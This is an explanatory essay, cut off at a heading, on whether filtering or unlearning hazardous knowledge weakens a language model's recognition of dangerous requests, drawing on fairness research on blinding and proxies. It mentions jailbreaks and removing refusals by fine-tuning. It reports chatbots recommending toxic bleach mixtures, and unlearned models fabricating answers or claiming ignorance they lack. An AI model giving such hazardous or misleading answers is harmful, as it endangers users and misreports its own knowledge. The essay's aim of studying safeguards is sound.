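# Does removing hazardous knowledge weaken a model's ability to recognize hazardous requests?

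## What does it mean to remove hazardous knowledge, and what does refusing require?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Some of that text covers dangerous subjects, such as the biology of pathogens or the weak points of software. Developers have begun to exclude such material from training data, or to delete what a model has already learned from it. But a model that has lost this knowledge might also fail to recognize when someone is asking for help with something dangerous.

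### How a model learns, and how it learns to refuse

During pretraining, a model processes web-scale text and adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies this as the stage in which a model's core knowledge forms. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on selected examples, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

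Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning in which developers pair hazardous requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers, hoping the model will extend the pattern to new requests. Because the hazardous knowledge stays in the model, users can still get at it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also fine-tune the refusals away. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of its own filtering experiment, people sometimes remove refusals by accident while training an open model for an unrelated purpose.

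Removal is appealing because, as EleutherAI argues, a model that does not know how to make a bomb will be of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses anything.

### Two ways to take knowledge out

Pretraining data filtering removes text on chosen subjects from the corpus before a model trains on it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness, dropped the documents above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the full paper on EleutherAI's experiment, describes a two-stage filter. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two of about 6,000 listed technical terms, and a small classifier then reviews the flagged documents. Screening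 more than 400 million documents this way added less than 1% to the training computation.

Both teams used document filtering, which keeps or discards whole texts. Token filtering works on individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, flagged tokens that belonged to the unwanted subject, then either hid them from the model or left them visible without training the model to predict them. If an article about water-saving greenhouses mentions salmonella in a single sentence, a token filter can drop the mention and keep the rest of the article. The filter has to consider context, since the word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

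Unlearning is applied to a model after pretraining. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define its aim as a system that no longer shows the knowledge in a chosen set of examples and performs as before on everything else. In both unlearning and filtering, researchers call the knowledge they want to remove the forget domain and the knowledge they want to keep the retain domain. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the forget domain is medicine, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, which their models were too small to learn to any meaningful degree. The retain domain includes biology, which is closely related to medicine.

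The two domains usually overlap because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A defender who patches a software vulnerability and an attacker who exploits it need many of the same facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) therefore describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness, using coding skill as its example.

Filtering has nonetheless spread among the leading developers, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), but the word covers very different practices. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered its pretraining data and also gave it separate safety training. Most of the filtering it describes concerns sexual content and personal data, and the developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms in future models. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that none of the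 companies that reported filtering for safety explained how they did it, how much text they removed or what difference it made. If a developer reports only that it filtered its data, readers can therefore tell almost nothing about which hazardous knowledge the model lacks.

### What a competent refusal involves

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a strong bathroom cleaner made from bleach and vinegar. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* explains why this is a bad idea. Bleach and an acid, such as vinegar, give off chlorine gas. Bleach and ammonia produce chloramines, which are also toxic. A good response to the request takes four steps:

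1. Notice the subject: the question is about mixing cleaning chemicals.
2. Judge the request: this particular mixture is dangerous, whereas bleach diluted with water is an ordinary cleaner.
3. Decline to give the recipe.
4. Explain or redirect: say that the mixture releases chlorine, and suggest using one product by itself.

A model needs little knowledge to notice what a request is about. The words "mix" and "bleach" reveal the subject, and a model could learn to be careful around them without knowing the chemistry. Declining takes even less knowledge, because the model can use a stock phrase.

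Judging is harder, because a request often doesn't mention the hazard. The Washington State Department of Health warns that urine contains ammonia, so a person who asks about scrubbing a cat's litter box with bleach is asking about a dangerous mixture without naming the second chemical. A list of alarming words would not catch that request. Explaining a refusal also seems to require the knowledge, at least if the explanation is to be specific and true. A model can say that it doesn't discuss chemical mixtures without knowing any chemistry, but it must have learned something about chlorine to explain why this mixture is more dangerous than soap and water.

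A model trained on an ordinary corpus has what it needs for all four steps in the bleach-and-vinegar example. If developers cut every statement about what bleach reacts with from the corpus, the resulting model may supply the recipe, since nothing it has learned distinguishes vinegar from any other cleaning product. If its refusal training covered all questions about mixing cleaners, it may decline, but it will probably also refuse to help someone dilute bleach with water. It may invent a reason for refusing. Or it may admit that it does not know what the mixture does, which is better than giving the recipe but still leaves the user without a warning.

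Knowledge does not guarantee a good answer either. Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar* reports that the chatbot offered a recipe for cleaning bins with vinegar and, optionally, bleach. When the user objected, it replied at once that the combination creates chlorine gas, which looks like knowledge that the model had and failed to use. In WAKA's *What The Tech*, a television reporter asked several assistants how to clean mold off a washing machine. Most gave safe advice, but Amazon's Alexa Plus recommended bleach and then vinegar. It acknowledged the danger only after the reporter had described it, so this exchange is weak evidence of the model's prior knowledge.

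When a model misses a hazard, it is often impossible to tell from the outside whether it lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to apply it. Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) describes a supermarket's recipe bot that was given ammonia and bleach as ingredients and returned instructions for an "aromatic water mix". The underlying model may never have learned that mixing the two produces chloramines, or it may have learned this without any training that connected it to a request for recipes.

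In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three models harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of them in languages with plenty of text on the web, but only 43.9% in languages with very little. Yet even in languages where refusal had fallen sharply, the models' activations (the intermediate numbers they compute while processing a prompt) still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Many of these failures therefore occurred even though information about harm was present in the model.

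*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports the same division with experiments that changed models' activations directly. Shifting the activations in one direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Shifting them in another direction tended to make models use the language of refusal without changing their judgment of harm. Judging and declining are thus separate steps in actual models, so a model that doesn't refuse a request may still have judged it harmful.

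### Capability and recognition

Capability here means being able to give correct, usable help with a task. Recognition means being able to tell that a request or a text is hazardous. People often have recognition without capability. A parent who knows only that bleach must never be mixed with another cleaner can't name the gas or say how much of it would form, but will still stop a child from mixing them.

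Developers who filter hope for a model like that parent, and there is some reason to think it possible. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled about a thousandth of a percent or less of a model's weights. This greatly reduced the model's ability to produce harmful answers, but it could still recognize harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. A little further training largely restored the harmful answers, so the knowledge had still been there. The experiment therefore separated recognizing harm from producing it in a model that knew the subject, but it didn't test a model that had never learned it.

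Barez and colleagues suspect that this case will go worse. They write that removing dual-use knowledge "can create blind spots in the model's safety mechanisms". A model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to spot and avoid similar ones in a new setting. They argue for this but report no experiment of their own on it. Jeff Wu raised a related worry in 2021.

We therefore need evidence on two questions. The first is whether the capability returns. A model might piece it together from related material that the filter left behind. Fairness researchers know this problem well. Withholding an attribute such as race from a decision system, which they call blinding or "fairness through unawareness", often fails because the system can partly recover the attribute from a correlated fact, called a proxy. Somebody can also restore the capability through further training,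 and tamper resistance measures how much training that takes.

The other question is whether the model can still recognize hazardous requests. Success on one question does not imply success on the other. The main worry is that a model could regain the capability, for example from a document a user pastes into the prompt, but not the ability to recognize that the request is dangerous.

### How researchers measure each

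Researchers usually measure capability with a multiple-choice test. WMDP, the most common one in this field, asks about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%, and only the margin above that indicates knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on such questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% after filtering. The margin above guessing therefore fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, a loss of one third. The small initial margin also shows that the unfiltered model knew little. WMDP accuracy is at best an indirect measure of capability, because a model that can choose the right option out of four may still be unable to give usable help.

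Researchers mostly judge recognition from a model's behaviour. The refusal rate is the share of hazardous requests that a model declines. A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, so the figure means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model also declines. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program) and is refused because of the word "kill". *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal, so models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore subtract the over-refusal rate from the refusal rate and call the difference selectivity. Measuring selectivity would reveal the problem with the ignorant model that has a blanket rule about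 cleaning products.

A linear probe tests recognition more directly. Researchers record a model's activations on two kinds of text, such as hazardous and harmless, and fit a simple classifier to tell them apart. High probe accuracy means that the activations carry the distinction, but the model may not act on it, as the low-resource languages showed. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model can also refuse a request it internally classes as harmless, so refusal alone does not show that the model recognized a hazard.

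### Why a bad answer is not a refusal

A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject will often answer questions about it badly. A bad answer may fairly count as a safety success when judging the model's capability, but not when judging whether it recognizes hazardous requests.

Rathi and Radford put ordinary health questions to models trained on text without medical content. One model linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. Another described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Neither model refused to answer. Rathi and Radford graded these answers for relevance, coherence and correctness, and rightly tested refusal in a separate experiment.

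Unlearning produces similarly broken output. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. One model made up a description of the drug and another produced repetitive tokens. Low accuracy on WMDP doesn't show whether a model gave responses like these or honestly refused, so Gu and colleagues also report a rejection rate, the share of questions on which the model explicitly declines or says that it is unsure. They also found the reverse failure, where one method taught a model to say "I don't know" while it could still pick out many of the right answers on the multiple-choice test.

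The share of false refusals can be large. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave small models harmful requests in English, told them to reply in Chinese or Hindi, and audited answers already labelled non-harmful. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were excuses about language difficulties or failed attempts at the task. Weak language skills inflated the safety score in that study, and missing knowledge could do the same.

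An honest "I don't know" is different from a refusal on safety grounds. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) separates the two, but many grading schemes do not. The instructions to the automated judge in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) sensibly count a warning or a safe alternative as a refusal, provided that the harmful content is absent. They also count any response that "avoided providing" the content, which might include an evasive answer from a model that lacks the knowledge. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. A garbled recipe for bleach and vinegar fits none of them well, because the model tried to help and gave no warning, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on which part of the recipe is wrong.

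## Why does hiding a sensitive attribute from a decision system often fail?

A bank that trains a model on its past lending decisions may teach the model any prejudice in those decisions. The bank can try to prevent this by deleting race from the data before training, which is called blinding. Researchers have studied blinding closely, so it is a natural precedent for withholding other kinds of information from a model.

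Proxies are one reason why blinding fails. Another is that people may need the attribute in order to notice a bias and correct it.

Hiding a sensitive attribute often fails because other data can act as a proxy for it, a problem that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues call redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They point out that deleting the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had predicted this from the sexual preferences of his male friends. In redlining, an older case, a lender who refuses to do business in certain neighbourhoods can turn away people of colour without recording anyone's race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a proxy may be a single feature, such as the name on a CV, or a combination, such as a person's browsing history. A proxy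 can have an effect even if nobody knows it exists.

### How a proxy brings the attribute back

Let Y be the outcome that a model predicts, with 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal. Let a be the applicant's group, and let X be everything the model receives about the applicant. A blinded model that predicts as accurately as it can will give each applicant the average outcome among people with the same X. A standard identity of probability theory breaks that average down by group:

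E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(a | X) · E[Y | X, a]

The right-hand side multiplies each group's average outcome among people with these features by the probability that a person with these features belongs to that group, then adds up the results. This average contains an implicit guess about the person's group, even though nobody programs the model to make one, so deleting the column for a from the data doesn't delete a from the right-hand side. If X reveals the group exactly, the blinded model gives the same scores as a model that had the attribute.

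Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have past approval rates of 30% and 60%. A scoring system that isn't given group membership uses only a postcode marker, which applies to 800 people in the first group and 200 in the second. Within each group, approval rates are the same with or without the marker. Of the 1,000 people with the marker, 80% belong to the first group, so their score is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.36. For people without the marker, the proportions are reversed and the score is 0.54.

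The first group's average score is therefore 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.396, and the second group's is 0.504. The gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.108, which is 36% of its original size.

Blinding has removed almost two thirds of the gap, but by treating people as typical of their postcode. The scores of the 200 members of the second group who have the marker drop from 0.60 to 0.36 because of where they live. Whether the remaining gap of 0.108 is unjust depends on what caused the original one. If the past approvals were prejudiced, the remaining gap is leftover prejudice. If they reflected a real difference in ability to repay, blinding has only made the scores less accurate.

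Lenders usually know more than a postcode. Suppose that they have several markers, each of which applies to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and that within each group the markers are independent of one another. The formula then gives these results:

| Number of markers | Gap between group averages | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.159 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.198 | 66% |
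| 5 | 0.243 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.285 | 95% |

With ten markers, deleting the attribute removes little information. The odds that someone with eight of the ten belongs to the first group are 4,096 to 1. Real proxies overlap, as postcode and income do, so each new one adds less than in this table, but a dataset may contain hundreds of them.

The bank could also delete the proxies. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses the term "suppression" for removing the attribute together with everything that correlates highly with it. In the one-marker example, this closes the gap completely, because without the postcode everyone scores 0.45. Suppression works less well when there are many weak proxies. A marker that applies to 60% of one group and 40% of the other preserves only 4% of the gap by itself, and its correlation with the attribute is too weak for it to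 be removed. Fifty independent markers of that kind would restore about 78% of the gap. Suppression also discards any other useful information in the deleted features.

### Race in X-rays

Image models can predict a patient's race from an X-ray alone, although radiologists generally believe that they themselves cannot. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including those from hospitals that had contributed no training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

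The team then looked for the proxy. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 in one collection of chest X-rays. Adding noise reduced the AUCs to between 0.74 and 0.80, and one ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole. The researchers never found a feature whose removal would have solved the problem.

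These models were trained on race labels, which a blinded model would not have. In *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues therefore also trained one model to detect disease and another to recognize when two X-rays came from the same patient. They then froze each model and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, so both models had encoded information about race without being trained to. The disease model could therefore have used race in its diagnoses, but this result doesn't show that it did.

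The result does not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* repeated the test on ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately but did much worse on race, and performance did not carry over well between institutions. The success they had seemed to come from known differences between the patient populations. How much of a hidden attribute a model can recover therefore has to be tested for each kind of data.

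### Gender in word vectors

Engineers can also try to remove an attribute from what a model has already learned. Language software often represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, with similar vectors for words used in similar ways. Vectors trained on ordinary text pick up stereotypes. For example, subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction, and "nurse" lies towards the female end of it.

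*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias in word vectors. One edits finished vectors so that words such as "nurse" have no component along the gender direction. The other trains new vectors to concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users then drop. Both methods greatly reduced the bias as their inventors had defined it.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and used a standard algorithm to sort their treated vectors into two clusters, without using any gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy for the first method and 85.6% for the second. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original bias of 88.9% of those words for the first method and 96.5% for the second, compared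 with more than 98% before treatment.

After the treatment, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The treatment moved the words relative to the gender direction but barely changed their positions relative to each other. Gonen and Goldberg chose the most stereotyped words, which are the easiest to sort, and did not measure any decisions. However, a program that screens CVs could learn to favour men from these leftover patterns.

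### What LEACE can guarantee

Both methods used a direction chosen in advance, with no guarantee that it captured gender. *LEACE* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere, starts from a theorem about texts that are represented as vectors and divided into groups. The average vector is the same in every group if and only if no linear predictor can guess a text's group from its vector better than a constant answer would. "Better" here means a lower expected error under any convex loss, a class that includes the usual training objectives.

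One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average vector. Under a convex loss, the spread of individuals around that average cannot reduce the expected error. So if all groups have the same average vector, the predictor does no better than one that gives everyone the same answer.

To make the averages equal, LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure) changes each vector x as follows:

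r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled data correlate with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes all linear information about the group. Of all edits of this general form that do so, this one changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

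The researchers tried this on short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT. Afterwards, a linear classifier could guess a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gender gap, a measure of how differently the classifier recognized women and men of the same profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, about four fifths of its original size.

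*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws a distinction that probably explains how a gap can return when no linear trace of gender remains. LEACE equalizes the averages for women and men over the whole population, not within each profession. Female and male nurses may still differ in one direction and female and male surgeons in the opposite one, so that the differences cancel overall. A classifier that separates nurses from surgeons can still use these differences.

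The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear predictors. For example, if half of one group has the value −1 and the other half +1, while everyone in the other group has the value 0, both averages are 0 and the theorem applies, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. The LEACE researchers conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear method without destroying useful information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose.

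Even linear erasure makes a model's predictions much worse when the model depends on the erased concept. The same researchers removed linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

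### Why a missing attribute makes bias harder to find and correct

Hiding a sensitive attribute can cause errors even when the system cannot infer it from other data. Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which a minority steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An employer who knows only the majority's habits, and ignores which group an applicant belongs to, will look for talent in finance and hire the wrong members of the minority. The employer may still hire the same proportion of both groups, so a check on hiring rates would not reveal the mistake. To interpret a finance degree correctly, the employer needs to know the applicant's group.

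Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, go further and argue that blinding an algorithm to race "may do harm". They separate the prediction from its use. A preference for fairness, in their view, should not change how anyone estimates an applicant's prospects. It should change what the decision-maker does with the estimate, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. In their empirical example, on college admissions, including race increased both equity and efficiency. This makes sense, because a college that wants to admit more Black students must still choose among Black applicants, and it will choose better with a predictor that is accurate for them. (A language model that stopped noticing race also became more biased, though by a different route.)

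The argument depends on the decision-maker wanting to be fair. A prejudiced admissions office could use the same predictor and reverse the thresholds to keep Black applicants out.

Correcting a bias also requires detecting it, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Auditors who lack this information often guess it from proxies. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that decisions can be perfectly independent of the guessed group and still depend on the true one. Take four districts of equal size, in which 95%, 55%, 45% and 5% of the residents belong to group A and the rest to group B. An auditor who guesses each resident's group from the district's majority will assign everyone in the first two districts to A and everyone in the last two to B. Suppose a lender approves everyone in the second and fourth districts and nobody in the other two. The auditor will find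 approval rates of 50% in both guessed groups, but the true rates are 30% for A and 70% for B.

Dwork and colleagues observe that an auditor can test a classifier for fairness using data that the classifier never receives. A bank that withholds race from its lending model can therefore still be audited properly, but only if it has recorded race for the auditor to use.

### Where blinding earns its place

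Part of the case for blinding holds even if it doesn't narrow any gap. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Blind Justice* that the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution bars public officials from basing decisions on a defendant's race. The underlying moral idea is that people should answer for what they did, not for what is statistically common among people like them. Blinding doesn't fully satisfy that idea, since relying on a proxy still means judging people by their similarity to others. But it does prevent the plainest wrong, in which an official sees a person's race and treats them worse for it. Setting a separate threshold for each race, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, is in tension with the same principle.

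Blinding has also worked better when the decision-maker is a person and somebody controls everything that person receives. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research in which anonymized CVs led to more interviews for women and minorities. The advantage disappeared at the interview, where interviewers could see the candidates.

Their own project applied the idea to criminal charges. In many American jurisdictions, a prosecutor decides whether to charge someone based largely on a written police report. The team built a program that redacts race, physical descriptions such as hair colour, people's names, and locations from the report. It also redacts police officers' names, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed. The prosecutor records a preliminary decision on the redacted report, then reviews the complete file and must explain in writing any change to the decision.

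To test the redaction, the team asked an expert to estimate from redacted reports how likely it was that a case involved a Black person. The expert achieved an AUC of 0.70, while a statistical model given only the alleged offences achieved 0.63. Prosecutors have to know the alleged offence, so the program had removed most of the clues to race that could be removed. Blurring the X-rays lowered the AUC about as far, to between 0.64 and 0.72, but Banerjee and colleagues expected that much degradation to impair diagnosis too. The redaction program left most reports otherwise intact. A plausible reason is that the reports are text, and most of the words that reveal race are of known kinds. Prosecutors also lack the thousands of past cases from which a trained model could learn subtler clues.

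It is still unclear whether the redaction makes charging fairer. Charging rates barely changed in the pilot, but the team had already found little sign of unequal treatment in that office, so there was little to correct. California has nevertheless required race-blind charging statewide since January 2025, though prosecutors may exempt some kinds of cases, including homicides and hate crimes. Seven months later, Law360 (2025) reported that some offices had missed the deadline because they lacked money or suitable software. It also reported a worry that the policy might hinder other reforms that depend on recognizing racial disparities.

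*Justice without Sight*, a law-review critique, argues that hiding race from prosecutors cannot undo what shaped a case before it reached them. If the police arrest Black people on weaker grounds, for example, redacting their names does not remove that bias from the file.

A randomized trial would be a better test, and Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023, *Blind Justice*) registered one with about 49,000 planned cases at five sites. It is designed to test whether redaction changes the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. It would also show whether redaction leads prosecutors to charge more people overall, perhaps because they feel less empathy for someone without a name. The registry entry, last updated in December 2024, lists no results. The researchers can measure the gap only if the records keep the information about race that prosecutors do not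 see at first.

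## Does the failure of race-blindness carry over to hazardous knowledge?

A lender or prosecutor becomes race-blind when somebody withholds information about race, but a language model can become race-blind without losing any information, if training makes it less likely to interpret a prompt as being about race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that this had happened to Meta's Llama 3, and that its answers had become more biased in the process. Removing hazardous knowledge might make a model worse at noticing danger in the same way, but only if the two cases are similar enough.

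### How Llama 3 became blind to race

Sun and colleagues first compared two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had the same pretraining. The aligned version had also gone through alignment training, which is fine-tuning to make a model helpful and harmless and usually includes refusal training.

The team wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. An explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees with a stereotype, for example that black is more related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". An implicit prompt lists the two objects and tells the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Other prompts replace the objects with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or with words for innocence and guilt. An unbiased model would agree with about 0% of the explicit stereotypes. On the implicit prompts it would choose at random, pairing "black" with the negative word 50%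 of the time.

Alignment training cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%, but implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An auditor who only asked the aligned model for its opinions would have thought it had become much less biased.

When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. When told to treat black and white purely as colours, it made that pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as with no instruction. Without an instruction, the aligned model therefore behaved as if "black" meant a colour.

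To check this inside the model, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the 8-billion-parameter version. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. In this case it had three steps:

1. Ask the model whether the placeholder word "something" refers to race or color, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Run an implicit prompt and save the activations for "black" and "white" at one of the model's layers (its successive stages of computation).
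3. Repeat the question from step 1 with the saved activations in place of the placeholder's, and record the probabilities again.

If the model had processed "black" as a race in step 2, the answer "race" should become more likely in step 3. The race-blind score summarizes the change:

race-blind score = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

Each ΔP is the change in an answer's probability between steps 1 and 3, averaged over all the layers from which the activations came. If patching raises the probability of "color" by 0.15 and lowers that of "race" by 0.04, for example, the score is 0.19. A positive score means that the activations carry the colour meaning more strongly, and a negative score means that they carry the racial one. The implicit prompts gave these scores:

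| Words in the prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", unexplained | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with each race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The base model kept both meanings in play. The aligned model treated the unexplained words just like declared colours.

Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model's safeguards respond to the concept of race. A name like DeShawn evokes that concept, so the model avoids the stereotype. When the model interprets "black" as a colour, the safeguards don't activate.

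### Making the model notice race again

If this explanation is right, making the model more aware of race should reduce its bias. Sun and colleagues tried this in two ways on the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, whose implicit bias started at 97.3%.

The researchers first saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed implicit prompts. This reduced bias to 71.2%. Inserting them worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

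They then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous sentence about black and white received a reply about race. This reduced implicit bias to 42.4%, slightly below the 50% that would indicate no bias. Fine-tuning only the early layers worked just as well, but fine-tuning only the late layers left it at 58.7%.

As the model became more aware of race, its explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5% with early-layer fine-tuning and to 0.5% with fine-tuning of every layer. However, the versions with changes to the late layers or to all layers gave no clear answer in about 17% of responses, compared with 0.7% before the changes, so part of their improvement may come from avoiding the question. The early-layer version's improvement is more convincing because it gave no clear answer in only 3.7% of responses.

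These interventions are good evidence that noticing race reduces the bias, but weaker evidence for the full explanation. If a safeguard had only failed to activate, the aligned model should have been about as biased as the base model, at 64.1%. Its bias rose to 91.4%, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps the aligned model applies the negative associations of the colour black more consistently. Sun and colleagues say they do not know where those associations come from. Also, the team studied the mechanism in the 8-billion-parameter model, which still had an explicit bias of 61.1% after alignment training, whereas the larger model's explicit bias was low.

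One might also object that pairing the colour black with a revolver is not racial bias. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if people can plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever its cause. They acknowledge that they tested only one ambiguous pair of words, one family of models, and few practical tasks.

Other researchers have found the gap between explicit and implicit bias in more models. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* reports implicit bias in eight aligned models, across 21 stereotypes. But alignment training doesn't always increase implicit bias. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models to prefer harmless answers, and explicit bias fell almost to zero while implicit bias stayed roughly constant. They also found that the gap was wider in larger base models, before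 any alignment training.

The difference may come from the prompts. Zhao and colleagues represented race with names, which are rarely ambiguous. Race also had the lowest implicit score of the six stereotypes in every large model they tested, as Sun's results with names would lead us to expect. Newer models that reason before answering may behave differently, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* finds that reasoning reduces some implicit biases.

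### Wu's case for teaching instead of filtering

In a 2021 blog post, *Filtering vs finetuning*, Jeff Wu argued against keeping models ignorant of racism. Even if developers remove every racist document from the training data, a user can still ask the model for an essay supporting an overtly racist thesis. The model may be able to write it, because the user has supplied the claim and the model has learned from other essays how to argue for one.

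Wu preferred to leave the racist text in, let the model learn from it during pretraining, and then use fine-tuning to teach the model how to behave, for instance by arguing against the thesis. Wu compared this to raising an anti-racist child by teaching the child about racism and how to combat it, but called the analogy "a very imperfect" one. Wu conceded that fine-tuning takes more work, because developers need good examples and have to decide what behaviour they want, but criticised filtering for letting them avoid that decision.

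Wu also predicted that as models improved, filtering would work less well, because they would generalize better from the remaining text, and fine-tuning would work better, because they would need fewer examples to learn the intended values. Wu, whose job included work on fine-tuning, offered no experiments and had no strong opinion about what developers should do at the time.

The evidence on model size so far goes against the prediction. Rathi and Radford, who cite Wu's post, found that filtering medical text became more effective as their models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. But these models are tiny by current standards, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a lot from the few passages that a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt.

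Some experimental evidence supports the comparison with children. Kellogg School's *In blind pursuit of racial equality?* (2010) describes a study of pupils aged 8 to 11. Half received a storybook that promoted racial justice by playing down race, and half received one that promoted it by valuing racial differences. All the pupils then heard about a white child who excluded a black child from his birthday party. In the first group, 10% perceived discrimination, compared with 43% in the second. When the story described an unprovoked assault on a black child, the figures were 50% and 77%.

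The study had no neutral group, so the second storybook may have raised the children's sensitivity as much as the first one lowered it. Neither book removed any facts, either. The children in both groups presumably knew what race was, and the books changed how much attention they paid to it. That is closer to what happened to Llama 3 than to filtering.

### The argument in steps

The research on blinding, the experiment on Llama 3 and Wu's post together suggest a case against removing hazardous knowledge:

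1. A model's safeguards work only if the model represents whatever makes a request sensitive.
2. Removing hazardous knowledge weakens that representation, as alignment training weakened Llama 3's representation of race.
3. When a safeguard fails to activate, harm follows.
4. The removed knowledge returns through correlated information, as a hidden attribute returns through proxies.
5. Removal therefore produces a model that can still do harm and is worse at noticing when it is about to.

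### How much must a safeguard detect?

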